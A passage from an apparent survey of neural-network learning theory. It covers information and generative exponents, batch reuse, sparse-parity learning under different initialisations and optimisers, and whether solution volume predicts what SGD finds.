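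The leap measures only how hard it is to find the relevant bits, and fitting the function can still be difficult afterwards. In one simulation with Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network quickly found the inputs of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ but had difficulty fitting the terms. A five-layer network fitted them better and sooner. Fitting could be much harder with many relevant bits. For example, a target that contains every relevant bit as a separate term, plus one large parity over some of them, has leap 1, but the network still has to compute that parity.

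The leap also depends on the input distribution. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows that most sparse functions of bits have leap 1 under a random perturbation of the uniform distribution. A two-layer network of finite width can then learn them in linear time.

### The information exponent for Gaussian inputs

Much of the theory after 2020 uses Gaussian inputs, with labels that depend on one hidden direction:

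y = g(z), where z = w*·x

Here x has n independent standard normal entries, and w* is an unknown unit vector. Statisticians call this a single-index model. The learner has to find w*, much as a parity learner has to find S.

For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials play the role that parities play for bits. The first four non-constant ones are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, and any two of different degree are uncorrelated when z is standard normal. The information exponent of g is the lowest nonzero degree in its Hermite expansion. For example, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z has information exponent 3. The average of He₃(z)·z is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0, so the label has no linear correlation with the hidden direction. The quadratic correlation is also zero because He₃ is odd. The cube z³ equals He₃(z) + 3z, so its information exponent is 1.

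Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced this exponent through the shape of the loss in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020). Let q be the overlap between a unit's direction and w*. At a random start, q is about 1/√n. If the information exponent is p, the loss near q = 0 falls in proportion to qᵖ, so q grows at a rate proportional to q^(p−1), as the new weights do in a leap. They prove that one-pass SGD needs on the order of n examples for p = 1, n log n for p = 2 and n^(p−1) for p ≥ 3, up to further logarithmic factors.

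For p ≥ 2, the search for a first noticeable overlap uses almost all of these examples. With n = 1,000 and the target He₃, it takes on the order of a million examples, while the remaining descent takes only a constant times n.

For Gaussian inputs, each new coordinate in a term counts toward the leap as many times as its degree, so He₃(x₁) and x₁x₂x₃ both have leap 3. In a simulation with n = 500, Abbe and colleagues found that a five-layer ResNet stayed on a plateau for He₃(x₁) but not for x₁ + He₃(x₁).

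Rotating Gaussian inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so the relevant leap is the largest over all rotations. In the original coordinates, the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has leap 1. In the rotated coordinates u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, it becomes √2·u₁ + (u₁² − u₂²)/2. Here u₂ appears only squared, so the leap is 2.

The n^(p−1) factor still appears in recent results for plain one-pass training. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (Waber, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026) studies targets whose r hidden directions are shifted copies of one another, where r grows more slowly than √n. For p ≥ 3, an ordinary network needs about r·n^(p−1) examples to find one of these directions. Sharing weights between the shifted positions, or training on all shifted copies of each example, removes the factor r but leaves n^(p−1).

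### Transforming the label

The information exponent and the leap describe learners that use the label only through its correlation with functions of the input. One-pass training with the square loss produces such a learner, because the label enters the gradient only through the average of y·∂f/∂θ. A general statistical query (SQ) learner can query the average of any bounded function φ(x, y), so it can first replace y with T(y).

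This makes a large difference for He₃. The polynomial z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2. A learner can therefore replace each label with 1 if it is above 2 and 0 otherwise, and the new label is linearly correlated with z. Cubing the label also works, since the average of y³z is 324 while the average of yz is 0.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent k* as the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the label. It proves that efficient SQ learners need at least about n^(k*/2) examples, under the usual conversion of tolerance to sample size, and gives an algorithm that succeeds with n^max(1, k*/2) examples.

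| g(z) | information exponent | generative exponent | one-pass SGD | best CSQ learner | best SQ learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He₃(z) | 3 | 1 | n² | n^1.5 | n |
| He₄(z) | 4 | 2 | n³ | n² | n |
| z²·exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | n³ | n² | n² |

The last three columns give the number of examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Every polynomial has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, and it is 2 exactly when the polynomial is even, so high degree is not a serious obstacle for SQ learners. But Damian and colleagues construct smooth functions with any generative exponent, so some single-index models remain hard.

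Transforming the label can help even when its average contains no information. Suppose y = ξz, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise independent of z. The average of y given z is always 0, so the information exponent is infinite. The average of y² given z is z², which determines the direction up to its sign, and the generative exponent is 2.

The SQ bound doesn't apply to every algorithm. When the labels have no noise, algebraic methods can learn some periodic functions from fewer examples than the bound requires, as Gaussian elimination does for parities.

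### Reusing a batch

SGD can implicitly transform labels if it uses the same examples twice. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens in two steps of gradient descent on one batch.

In the first step, each example x adds a multiple of y·x to the unit's weights. When the unit processes the same example again, its input w·x has shifted by an amount roughly proportional to y, because x overlaps strongly with itself. If h was the unit's input before the first step, the slope of the activation is now about σ′(h + cy) for some c, plus the effect of noise from the other examples. The second gradient therefore contains an average of

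y·σ′(h + cy)·x

Expanding the slope in powers of cy gives averages of y·x, y²·x, y³·x and so on. For He₃, the average of y·x is zero, but the average of y³·x points along the hidden direction. Fresh examples don't produce the shift because their inputs are independent of the labels that changed the weights.

Dandi and colleagues prove that two gradient steps on the same batch, with batch size proportional to n, are enough to find every direction that correlates linearly with some polynomial of the label. The theorem applies when only the hidden layer is trained and the activation is smooth with suitable derivatives. In simulations with n = 5,000, batches of 15,000 examples and a ReLU unit, reusing the batch produced a clear overlap with the hidden direction of He₃ in two steps, whereas fresh batches produced none.

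When examples are reused, a target with leap 3 can need only a constant times n examples. This disproved a conjecture in the 2023 leap paper, where Abbe and colleagues expected reuse to lower the number of examples only to about n^max(leap/2, 1), the CSQ limit for Gaussian inputs.

Reusing batches helps more slowly when the target is symmetric. For He₄, replacing z with −z leaves the label unchanged, so no transformation of the label correlates linearly with z. In the limit of large n, training did not find the direction within any fixed number of steps, with either fresh or repeated batches. The product x₁x₂x₃ of three Gaussian inputs has a similar problem, because flipping the signs of both x₁ and x₂ reverses x₁ but leaves the label unchanged.

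### Changing the loss

A different loss can also transform the label, even on fresh data. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) study learners that receive gradients of a chosen loss for an arbitrary model. They find that the complexity of finding the relevant bits depends crucially on that loss. With the square loss, these learners have the same complexity as CSQ learners.

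The target x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + 2x₁x₂x₃ shows why the loss matters. It has no single-bit terms, so its leap is 2. Its value y is 5 when all three bits are +1, −3 when exactly one bit is −1, and 1 otherwise. The average of y·x₁ is (5 − 3 − 1 − 1)/8 = 0, and by symmetry the same holds for x₂ and x₃, so the square loss gives no signal for any single bit.

The absolute loss |f(x) − y| has a slope of +1 when the output is above the label and −1 when it is below. While the output is close to zero, the gradient therefore depends on the sign of y, not its size. The average of sign(y)·x₁ is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/8 = −0.25, and by symmetry the other two bits have the same correlation, so the gradient contains a separate signal for each of the three relevant bits.

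Changing the loss doesn't help with every function. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, flipping x₂ and x₃ together leaves the label unchanged. So no transformation of the label can correlate with x₂ or x₃ alone, even after the learner has found x₁, and SGD still has to find x₂ and x₃ together.

### Why a parity stays hard

Transforming a parity's labels cannot add information, because the labels take only two values. As in the SQ lower bound, any function T of a ±1 label has the form T(y) = a + b·y for constants a and b, so the transformed label still has zero correlation with any other non-constant parity. Squaring the label helps with many Gaussian targets, but a parity's squared label is always 1.

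The same identity limits what batch reuse can achieve. For fixed h and c, the slope σ′(h + cy) is also a constant plus a multiple of y, so multiplying it by y produces no new function of the label. Changing the loss doesn't produce one either.

Products of Gaussian inputs are easier in this respect because the size of the label helps to identify each relevant input, even though its sign does not. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent standard Gaussians, the squared label x₁²x₂²x₃² tends to be larger when the relevant inputs are large, and its average product with x₁² − 1 is 2. A product of ±1 bits always has size 1, so its size doesn't help to identify the relevant bits.

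The argument rules out a gain from transforming the labels, but reusing examples can change how a network learns a parity in other ways, such as by allowing more gradient steps on the same number of examples.

### Networks that reach the SQ limit

Batch reuse alone had not brought two-layer networks down to the SQ limit for generative exponents k* above 2. The best guarantee for such networks had been about n^(k*−1) examples for k* ≥ 3. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach the limit for every k* with a modified gradient method that needs about n^max(1, k*/2) examples.

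They explain the gap by comparing the gradient's signal with its noise. Even if the label needs no transformation, the squared signal along w* is of order n^(−(k*−1)), while the squared length of a single example's gradient is of order n. Averaging over B examples reduces the noise and raises the ratio of squared signal to squared noise to about B·n^(−k*). A random vector already has a squared overlap of 1/n with w*, so a single step is useful only if B is at least about n^(k*−1).

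Chen and colleagues reduce the number of examples needed by carefully perturbing the weights at which they evaluate the gradient. They also transform the labels, either by reusing batches or by changing the loss. They tested the method on z²·exp(−z²), for which k* = 4, and found that the number of examples needed grew roughly as n², as predicted. If w* has only k nonzero entries, with k much smaller than √n, a version that exploits this sparsity needs about k^(k*) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The result shows what gradients on a two-layer network can achieve, but the method is not the SGD that people ordinarily use.

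A low generative exponent doesn't guarantee that learning is easy when labels are very noisy. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that, even in models with a low exponent, high noise can open a large gap between the number of examples needed to determine the answer and the number needed by efficient algorithms. The same mechanism can delay specialisation, the stage at which a network learns to tell several hidden features apart.

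### Training both layers together

The leap theorems apply to networks trained one layer at a time. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) analyse both layers training together in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They study an infinitely wide network that learns a single-index model by gradient flow on the population loss, with the output layer moving 1/ε times as fast as the hidden layer.

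The network provably learns the constant part of g in a time of order ε·log(1/ε) and the linear part in a time of order √ε·log(1/ε). Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had predicted both times with a non-rigorous calculation. If all the relevant coefficients are 1 and ε = 0.0001, the formulas, with their constant factors, give about 0.0009 for the constant part and 0.023 for the linear part. The quadratic part involves a longer timescale of order ε^(1/4), or about 0.1 here.

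Gerbelot and Mourrat show that the constant and linear parts still affect the dynamics of the quadratic stage after the network has learned them, which the earlier calculation ignored. As training approaches the quadratic part, a small fraction of the units grow strongly while the others rearrange in a way that preserves what the network has already learned. The analysis has no sampling noise, so it supports the order of the stages but doesn't show how many examples training needs.

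Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, take a less rigorous route to predicting whole loss curves. Their model replaces a two-layer network with one number aᵢ for each relevant input and one number b for each term of the target. For x₁ + x₁x₂, with Gaussian inputs scaled to variance 1, the loss is

½(1 − c₁b₁a₁)² + ½(1 − c₂b₂a₁a₂)²

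where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the activation and the original variances of the inputs. The numbers follow the gradient of this loss. Learning x₁ increases a₁, which strengthens the gradient for x₁x₂, so the model reproduces the staircase mechanism with only four variables.

These equations roughly predicted the loss curves of real two-layer networks on staircases with up to three terms, including when the loss dropped. They also predicted that a network learns He₂(x₁) in √2 times fewer steps than x₁x₂, other things being equal, and experiments confirmed this. Turnbull and colleagues did not derive the equations from the network's exact dynamics, and they call the agreement surprising. The model treats all hidden units as interchangeable, so its predictions become less accurate for targets where specialisation between units matters more.

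## Training choices that create or remove the signal

The leap and the information exponent measure how hard a target is to learn under one standard way of training. Changing the distribution of starting weights, the optimiser or the order of examples can raise the gradient signal for the same target to a usable size or reduce it to a negligible one.

### Random ±1 weights and Gaussian weights

The full parity is the product of all n input bits. Shoshani and Shamir prove that noisy gradient descent fails to learn it when a ReLU network with one hidden layer starts from Gaussian weights. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) prove that the same architecture learns it if each hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 at random.

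The input to a hidden unit with ±1 weights determines the full parity. Let zᵢ = wᵢxᵢ, which is +1 where weight and bit agree and −1 where they disagree. The unit's input is the sum of the zᵢ, which equals n minus twice the number of disagreements. The number of disagreements also determines the product of the zᵢ, which equals the full parity times the product of the unit's weights.

Each unit therefore has a modest correlation with the parity. With n = 4, the sum is 4 for one input and 2 for four inputs, and the ReLU outputs zero for the other eleven. The parity, which is the product of the zᵢ, is +1 for the first input and −1 for the next four, so the average of the parity times the unit's output is (4 − 4·2)/16 = −0.25. At n = 50 the correlation still has a magnitude of about 0.057, and it shrinks only as 1/√n.

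Training only the output layer is enough to exploit this. If the output weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on the correlation loss makes each output weight proportional to its unit's correlation with the parity. Each unit then adds a small multiple of the parity to the output, plus a random remainder. With on the order of n⁴ ReLU units, the remainders average out and the network classifies all 2ⁿ inputs correctly. If the ReLU's output is capped at 5, n² units are enough. A similar theorem covers parities that leave out a bounded number of bits, but requires more units.

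With Gaussian weights, each disagreement in sign between an input bit and its weight changes the sum by a different amount, so the sum no longer tracks whether the number of disagreements is odd or even. For a threshold unit on 201 bits, ±1 weights give a Fourier coefficient of about 0.028 at the full parity, which takes about 1,300 examples to detect. Shoshani and Shamir's bound puts the typical coefficient for Gaussian weights below 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which takes at least 10²¹ examples to detect.

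Abbe and colleagues turn this contrast into a more general test. They define the gradient alignment as the average squared distance between the population gradient on the target and the one on coin-flip labels. If it stays below ε at the starting weights and at Gaussian perturbations of them, accuracy after T steps of noisy gradient descent is at most

½ + T√ε/(2τ)

where τ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each gradient. With ε = 10⁻²⁰, τ = 0.001 and 100,000 steps, that is 50.5%. The theorem holds for any two-class target and any network with a linear output layer, but only for the correlation loss. Under that loss, coin-flip labels have zero average gradient, so training on them is a pure random walk and easy to analyse. For two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights, the alignment is exponentially small for every parity on at least half the bits.

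The success of ±1 weights is sensitive to noise. It provably survives when the Gaussian noise added to each weight has standard deviation up to a constant times 1/n, and provably disappears once that standard deviation is a large enough constant. What happens between these two levels is not known. In experiments on 50-bit inputs, with three hidden layers trained together by SGD on the hinge loss, test accuracy fell as the noise grew. Noise of 0.1 or 0.2 still allowed some learning at 50 bits, but not on longer inputs.

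Starting weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2 also failed. One disagreement on a weight of 2 changes the sum as much as two disagreements on weights of 1, so the sum no longer determines the parity. Setting a fifth or more of the ±1 weights to zero failed as well, because a first-layer unit with zero weight on even one bit has no correlation with the full parity.

### Width and luck

Setting some of the initial weights to zero helps a network learn a sparse parity, because a unit that ignores most irrelevant bits has a larger Fourier gap. Edelman and colleagues use this to show that a learner can solve a sparse parity with different combinations of data, network size, training time and luck.

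Their lower bound combines all four. It multiplies the number of parameters by the number of steps and by 1/τ², which is roughly the number of examples needed for gradient precision τ, then divides by a success probability p. If the result is at most half the number of candidate parities, then for at least one parity, worst-case gradient errors of size τ can hide the target for the whole run with probability at least 1 − p. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, half the number of candidates is 1.3 × 10²³. With a billion parameters, a million steps and a million examples, the product is 10²¹, so under such errors the chance of success on the hardest parity is at most about 0.8%.

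To show that networks can make such trades, Edelman and colleagues start each hidden unit with s randomly chosen weights at 1 and the rest at 0. Suppose n = 100, k = 4 and s = 11. About one unit in 12,000 starts with weight 1 on all four relevant bits. For that unit, the signal is as strong as if the input had only 11 bits, so detecting it takes on the order of 11³ (about 1,300) examples instead of 100³ (a million). A network is likely to contain such a unit only if it is wide.

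For even k, the full theorem covers a network with width of order (n/s)ᵏ trained on a fixed data set of about n²·s^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width does not grow with n, but the number of examples grows as n^(k+1). If s is constant, about n² examples are enough, but the width grows as nᵏ. Ignoring small gradients would remove the factor n² from the number of examples.

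Starting with fewer than k nonzero weights can also work. When n = 100 and k = 4, one in 825 of the units that start with two nonzero weights has both on relevant bits, so training has to identify only the other two. The number of examples needed then scales as n instead of n³. The proof shows that after one gradient step, the network contains a subnetwork that approximately computes the parity. Edelman and colleagues conjecture that further training selects this subnetwork.

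They then did about 200,000 training runs with ordinary SGD on fixed data sets, with up to 300 input bits and 100,000 hidden units. For n = 100, k = 4 and only 2,000 examples, 96% to 98% of runs succeeded at some widths. A full run of 100,000 steps with batches of 32 uses each of those examples 1,600 times. The known guarantees for fresh data need on the order of a million examples for this problem, so width and repetition can replace much of the new data. Runs on the smallest workable data sets took many more steps.

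Extra data sometimes reduced the success rate by more than chance variation, but extra width never did. In parts of the sweep, the rate rose with the number of examples, collapsed, and then recovered at still larger data sets. The data set sizes at which these changes occurred depended on weight decay, and Edelman and colleagues do not explain the changes.

To isolate the effect of lucky starting weights, researchers ran a smaller experiment in which they trained 100 units, each with two nonzero starting weights, on a parity of 5 out of 50 bits. They kept the five units with the largest final weights, returned them to their original starting weights and trained them again with different random batches. The error soon fell. When they gave the five units new random starting weights instead, most runs made little progress.

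The approach carries over only partly to real data. With the full training data, the best network had a lower error than the best random forest on seven of 16 tabular benchmark datasets. With 1% of the data, the network was better on only two, although the sparse-parity results would suggest the largest benefit there.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* uses effective width to measure how much the hidden units differ. Effective width is the number of dimensions needed to approximate all the units' outputs to a given accuracy, so a thousand near-copies of one unit have an effective width of about 1. For k-sparse parity with non-negative starting weights and gradient errors of up to τ, the critical effective width is about n^(k−1)τ². Below this width, the gradients can all be so small that replacing them with zeros stays within the allowed error, which leaves the hidden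 layer no information to learn from.

Small experiments with k = 3 and 5 to 11 input bits roughly fit this. The estimated effective width, summed over all steps until the network succeeded, grew approximately as n². But increasing the effective width past a certain point made networks fit the training data faster without generalising sooner, and increasing it further made them generalise later. This is possibly because the output layer fits the examples so quickly that little error remains to train the hidden layer. The result need not contradict the benefits that Edelman and colleagues found, because these runs varied the scale of the starting weights and the weight decay instead of the number of units.

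### Optimisers

Kou and colleagues match the statistical query bound with sign SGD and a gradient threshold, on a network with ±1 starting weights and the activation zᵏ. For a unit with output weight a = ±1, the push on the weight of bit j is

a·k × average of y·xⱼ·(w·x)^(k−1)

If bit j is irrelevant, y·xⱼ is a product of k + 1 bits, and no term of (w·x)^(k−1) contains that many, so the average is zero. If bit j is relevant, y·xⱼ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. Only the matching term of (w·x)^(k−1) contributes to the average, and the push is a·k! times the product of the other relevant weights. At the start of training, the push has size k!, regardless of n.

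Since w·x is typically about √n, each example adds noise of order n^((k−1)/2) to the gradient. Averaging over B examples divides this noise by √B, so batches of order n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors, bring it below the threshold. Irrelevant weights then get no gradient update, and weight decay shrinks them to nearly zero in about log n steps.

Taking the sign solves a second problem. Each relevant weight's push depends on the product of the others, so under plain gradient descent units with slightly larger weights would race ahead. Steps of a fixed size let all the useful units advance together, which matters because the final network needs many of them. For k = 2, units reading x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ combine as

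(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂

Kou and colleagues note that sign SGD behaves much like Adam, a widely used optimiser, under some settings. Their proof guarantees learning with fewer examples than the earlier guarantee of n^(k+1), but nobody has shown that plain SGD needs more examples than sign SGD on this problem.

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2024) proves that minibatch SGD can learn the parity of two of n input bits to a small error with n examples, up to logarithmic factors. A kernel method needs about n². The proof covers a ReLU network with both layers trained together on the logistic loss. In the first phase of training, the units evolve almost independently. Each unit's weights along one of the two useful directions, x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, grow exponentially from a small initial value, as expected for a leap of 2.

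In the second phase, the output layer amplifies this lead. A unit aligned with a useful direction gets a larger output weight, which increases the gradient on its hidden weights, and this raises the output weight further. A small fraction of successful units can then dominate the network. If the output weights were frozen at equal sizes, the useless parts of the hidden weights could grow at a comparable rate. Training the layers together therefore strengthens the signal here, although most proofs avoid joint training.

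*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the result to Gaussian inputs with the label −sign(x₁x₂), where examples can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between classes. The number of examples stays close to n, but the guarantee on the loss is weak. The guaranteed loss falls only as 1/√(log log n), which is about 0.6 before constants for n = 1,000,000. The guarantee is much better for inputs at a fixed distance from the boundary, each of which the network classifies correctly with high probability.

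An optimiser can also shorten grokking on a fixed data set. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) observed in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* that, in a network learning modular addition, a hidden layer's gradient matrix was far larger along some directions than others. Their method keeps the directions but makes the gradient equally large along all of them.

A linear model with two features, one of which varies much less than the other, illustrates the benefit of rescaling. Suppose the variances are 1 and 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, the error along the weak feature shrinks by 0.01% per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall a hundredfold. After rescaling, it shrinks by 10% per step and takes 44 steps. If the model can fit the training set using the strong feature alone but must correct the error along the weak one to do well on the test set, plain gradient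 descent produces a long plateau in test performance.

On sparse parity, egalitarian gradient descent generalised much earlier than the other methods tested, and on modular addition it needed only a few epochs. Plain SGD also eventually generalised on modular addition, so the choice of optimiser more clearly affected how long generalisation took than what solution the network learned. The theory covers the linear model, not the networks in these experiments.

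### Input distributions

Biasing the input bits turns a bare parity into a staircase. If every bit has mean μ, the average of y·xᵢ is μ^(k−1) for a relevant bit and μ^(k+1) for an irrelevant one. With k = 3 and μ = ½, these averages are 0.25 and 0.0625 for any n. On uniform inputs, the corresponding gap between relevant and irrelevant bits shrinks as 1/n for a three-bit parity.

Correlations among the relevant bits have a similar effect. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) prove that a two-layer network can learn sparse parities when the relevant bits are correlated and the rest are uniform. Suppose three relevant bits all share one random value in half of the examples, and the other half are uniform. In the first half the label equals the shared value, so over all the examples each relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label and each irrelevant bit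 has none. In their proof, the first gradient step is large on the relevant weights of suitable units and negligible on the others.

Such inputs make the task easier because the relevant bits are correlated with each other, so one could find them without using the labels.

Correlations between inputs can also help without singling out particular inputs. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, the label depends on a few hidden bits, and each observed input is a noisy copy of one of them. For example, there might be five hidden bits with 2,000 copies each, where each copy is flipped with probability 10%. A hidden unit with random weights of size 0.01 on all 10,000 inputs then has a combined weight of about 0.01 × √2,000 × 0.8, or 0.36, on each hidden bit, compared with 0.01 on a single independent input.

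The unit therefore depends noticeably on all five hidden bits before training starts, and the signal does not shrink as the number of inputs n grows. For a fixed number of hidden bits, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of log n, even if the label is the parity of those bits. The main theorem applies to training with one gradient step on the hidden layer, followed by training of the output layer. It assumes a polynomial activation of high degree and copies that stay informative as their number grows.

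### The order of the examples

Training a network on biased inputs first can help it learn from uniform ones. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) models such a curriculum, but its proof needs one very large gradient step. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) avoids that step and compares two orders of the same data.

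A fraction ρ of the training examples have mostly +1 bits, and the rest are uniformly random. The curriculum trains the hidden layer on the biased examples first, then trains the output layer on all the examples. It selects the biased examples by counting −1s, which doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant. Standard training draws every batch from the whole mixture.

Mixing shrinks the signal but not the noise. With k = 3, μ = ½ and ρ = 1%, the gap between relevant and irrelevant bits is 0.1875 on the biased examples but only 0.0019 on the mixture. Detecting the gap takes on the order of 28 examples if they are all biased, which is how many a mixed data set of 2,800 would contain, but about 280,000 if they are drawn from the mixture.

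The theorem compares the number of training steps with and without the curriculum. If ρ is below about n⁻⁴, a network trained with the curriculum learns a parity of k bits in about n steps, for any fixed k. Without the curriculum, no network of about the same size, whatever its depth, can learn parities of six or more bits in fewer than about n² steps of noisy SGD. The lower bound requires batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, or about 10¹⁶ for n = 100, which is too many for anyone to run. Abbe and colleagues report experiments in which the curriculum also helps under more ordinary conditions, but they have no lower bound for SGD without added noise.

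Labels for intermediate steps divide up the search more directly. Suppose each example of the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ also comes with the values of x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃, the lower steps of a staircase that the parity itself lacks. A learner that tests products one by one can first find the pair x₁x₂, then treat it as a single input and look for x₃, and then do the same with x₁x₂x₃ to find x₄. For n = 100, this takes at most 4,950 + 98 + 97 tests, compared with 3.9 million for the four-bit parity alone.

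### Which comparisons separate dynamics from volume

The order of the examples and the optimiser do not affect any solution's volume, so they can change the outcome only by changing the path that training takes. Similarly, the network and the task were the same in both versions of the five units that Edelman and colleagues retrained, but different starting points led to different results.

Most of these results show whether training finds the parity within a given number of steps, not which solution it reaches when several fit the data. Someone who believes that volume decides between solutions could accept that a poor optimiser takes longer to reach any of them. A network's failure on the full parity is also weak evidence against that belief, because weights that compute the full parity are presumably rare under a Gaussian distribution, so we would expect failure if volume did decide.

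The success of training from ±1 initial weights is harder to explain by the volume of solutions. In the one-step proof, the output weights start at zero, so no network drawn from the starting distribution computes the parity, yet one gradient step is enough to learn it. The comparison with Gaussian weights is still imperfect, because changing the starting distribution also changes the solution volumes.

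Faster learning is the weakest evidence for the role of gradient signal when it comes from new input distributions or extra labels, because these change which weights have low loss. For example, with 2,000 noisy copies of each hidden bit, a network can recover the bit from any large group of copies, so many more weight settings solve the task. The change both strengthens the gradient and enlarges the region of weight space that solves the task, so we can't tell from faster learning alone which one was responsible.

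## Whether solution volume predicts what training finds

In 2022, Chiang, Ni and colleagues argued in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, and that any bias of SGD is secondary. Their volume hypothesis is that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that generalise badly. An optimiser would then usually reach a good solution unless it was strongly biased towards bad ones.

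They tested this with guess and check, which uses no gradients. It draws random weights from the initial distribution, checks whether the network fits every training example, and repeats until one does. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, point out that this is equivalent to one random draw from the weights that fit. If those weights have volume p, the expected number of draws is 1/p. A network whose outputs were coin flips would, on average, fit 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 draws and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion, so guess and check is practical only for very small data sets.

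The hypothesis can be right about parameter space and still fail to predict what training finds. Most of the parameter volume that fits the training data might generalise well, while SGD finds atypical solutions that generalise better or worse. Guess and check shows what a typical solution is like, and comparing it with SGD on the same data shows whether training finds typical solutions.

Pakman and colleagues connect guess and check to classical learning theory. Suppose random weights compute the target function exactly with probability p*. Such weights always fit the data, so guess and check needs at most 1/p* draws on average, however many examples there are. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The chance that guess and check returns such a network is therefore at most

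(1 − ε)^m / p*

The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/p*, while the number of draws can grow with 1/p* itself.

### Sparse parities and search time

Solution volume does not explain how quickly SGD learns a sparse parity. Barak and colleagues note that, under standard architectures and initial weights, the probability that a random network correlates substantially with a sparse parity is 2^(−Ω(n)), which shrinks exponentially with the number of input bits, n. A random network depends on all its input bits to a similar degree, so the n − k irrelevant bits account for nearly all of its behaviour. To resemble the parity, it would need very small weights on almost every irrelevant bit, or enormous weights on the relevant ones.

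As a rough example, suppose n = 50, k = 3, and each of the 47 irrelevant bits has an even chance of getting small enough weights. The probability that all of them do is 2⁻⁴⁷, so guess and check would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁴ draws to find the parity. Doubling n would roughly square that number, whereas it only multiplies the number of SGD steps by a constant on small problems.

SGD therefore doesn't work by guess and check, but the volume hypothesis doesn't require it to. In the version Scherlis and Belrose defend, the optimiser lowers the loss, and volume determines only which low-loss region it reaches.

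### Parities over many bits

For parities over many bits, random sampling could succeed with a modest number of examples where SGD fails, but it would take far too long to run. Consider the parity of 15 out of 30 bits. A network with 15 threshold units can compute it, even with input weights restricted to −1, 0 or 1, thresholds to even numbers from −14 to 14, and output weights to ±1. There are about 2⁷⁸⁷ such networks. If all are equally likely, p* is at least 2⁻⁷⁸⁷, and the bound above implies that 5,300 examples are enough for an error below 10% with at least 99% probability.

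For parities over half the bits, the number of examples in this argument grows only as about n², because the number of weights does. Gradient methods need exponentially many. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' experiments, SGD already failed at around 30 bits, although they used a larger ReLU network. But guess and check might need as many as 2⁷⁸⁷ draws.

The example doesn't show that volume favours good solutions over bad ones. With 5,300 training examples, the expected number of these networks that fit the data and still have an error above 10% is far below 1. Any method that fitted the data would almost certainly generalise, so a gradient method that failed here would have failed to fit the data. Volume can affect which kind of solution is found only when there are few enough training examples for bad solutions to fit too.

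### Relative volume

If the fitting weights that generalise have volume G and those that fail to generalise have volume R, guess and check returns a network that generalises with probability G/(G + R). This depends only on the ratio of the two volumes, so making both a trillion times smaller would slow the search but leave the probability unchanged.

Sparse parity shows how the ratio changes with more data. Suppose networks that compute the parity of three particular bits out of 50 have a volume of 2⁻⁴⁷. Nearly all other random networks perform at chance on this task, so each fits m examples with probability about 2⁻ᵐ.

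| examples m | volume of fitting networks at chance | volume of the parity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁷ |
| 47 | 2⁻⁴⁷ | 2⁻⁴⁷ |
| 100 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁷ |

Twenty examples are enough to pick out the right triple from a list of 19,600, but guess and check would almost always return a network that performs at chance, because such networks occupy over 100 million times more of the fitting volume than networks that compute the parity. With 100 examples, the networks that compute the parity occupy 2⁵³ times more of it than those at chance. Networks that are partly right lose volume more slowly as examples are added, but by the bound above, 360 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 99% probability.

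If SGD also learned the parity from those 360 examples, it would reach the same solution as guessing, even though SGD uses a gradient and guessing needed 10¹⁴ tries. The parity results therefore show that volume doesn't determine how long the search takes or whether it succeeds. They don't show whether volume predicts which solution SGD reaches when it fits the data.

Pakman and colleagues attribute large solution volumes to simplicity bias, the tendency of random networks to compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. Sparse parities show that simplicity in this sense depends on the architecture. Specifying which three of 50 inputs matter takes fewer than 15 bits, yet a random network almost never computes their parity.

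### Image classification with few examples

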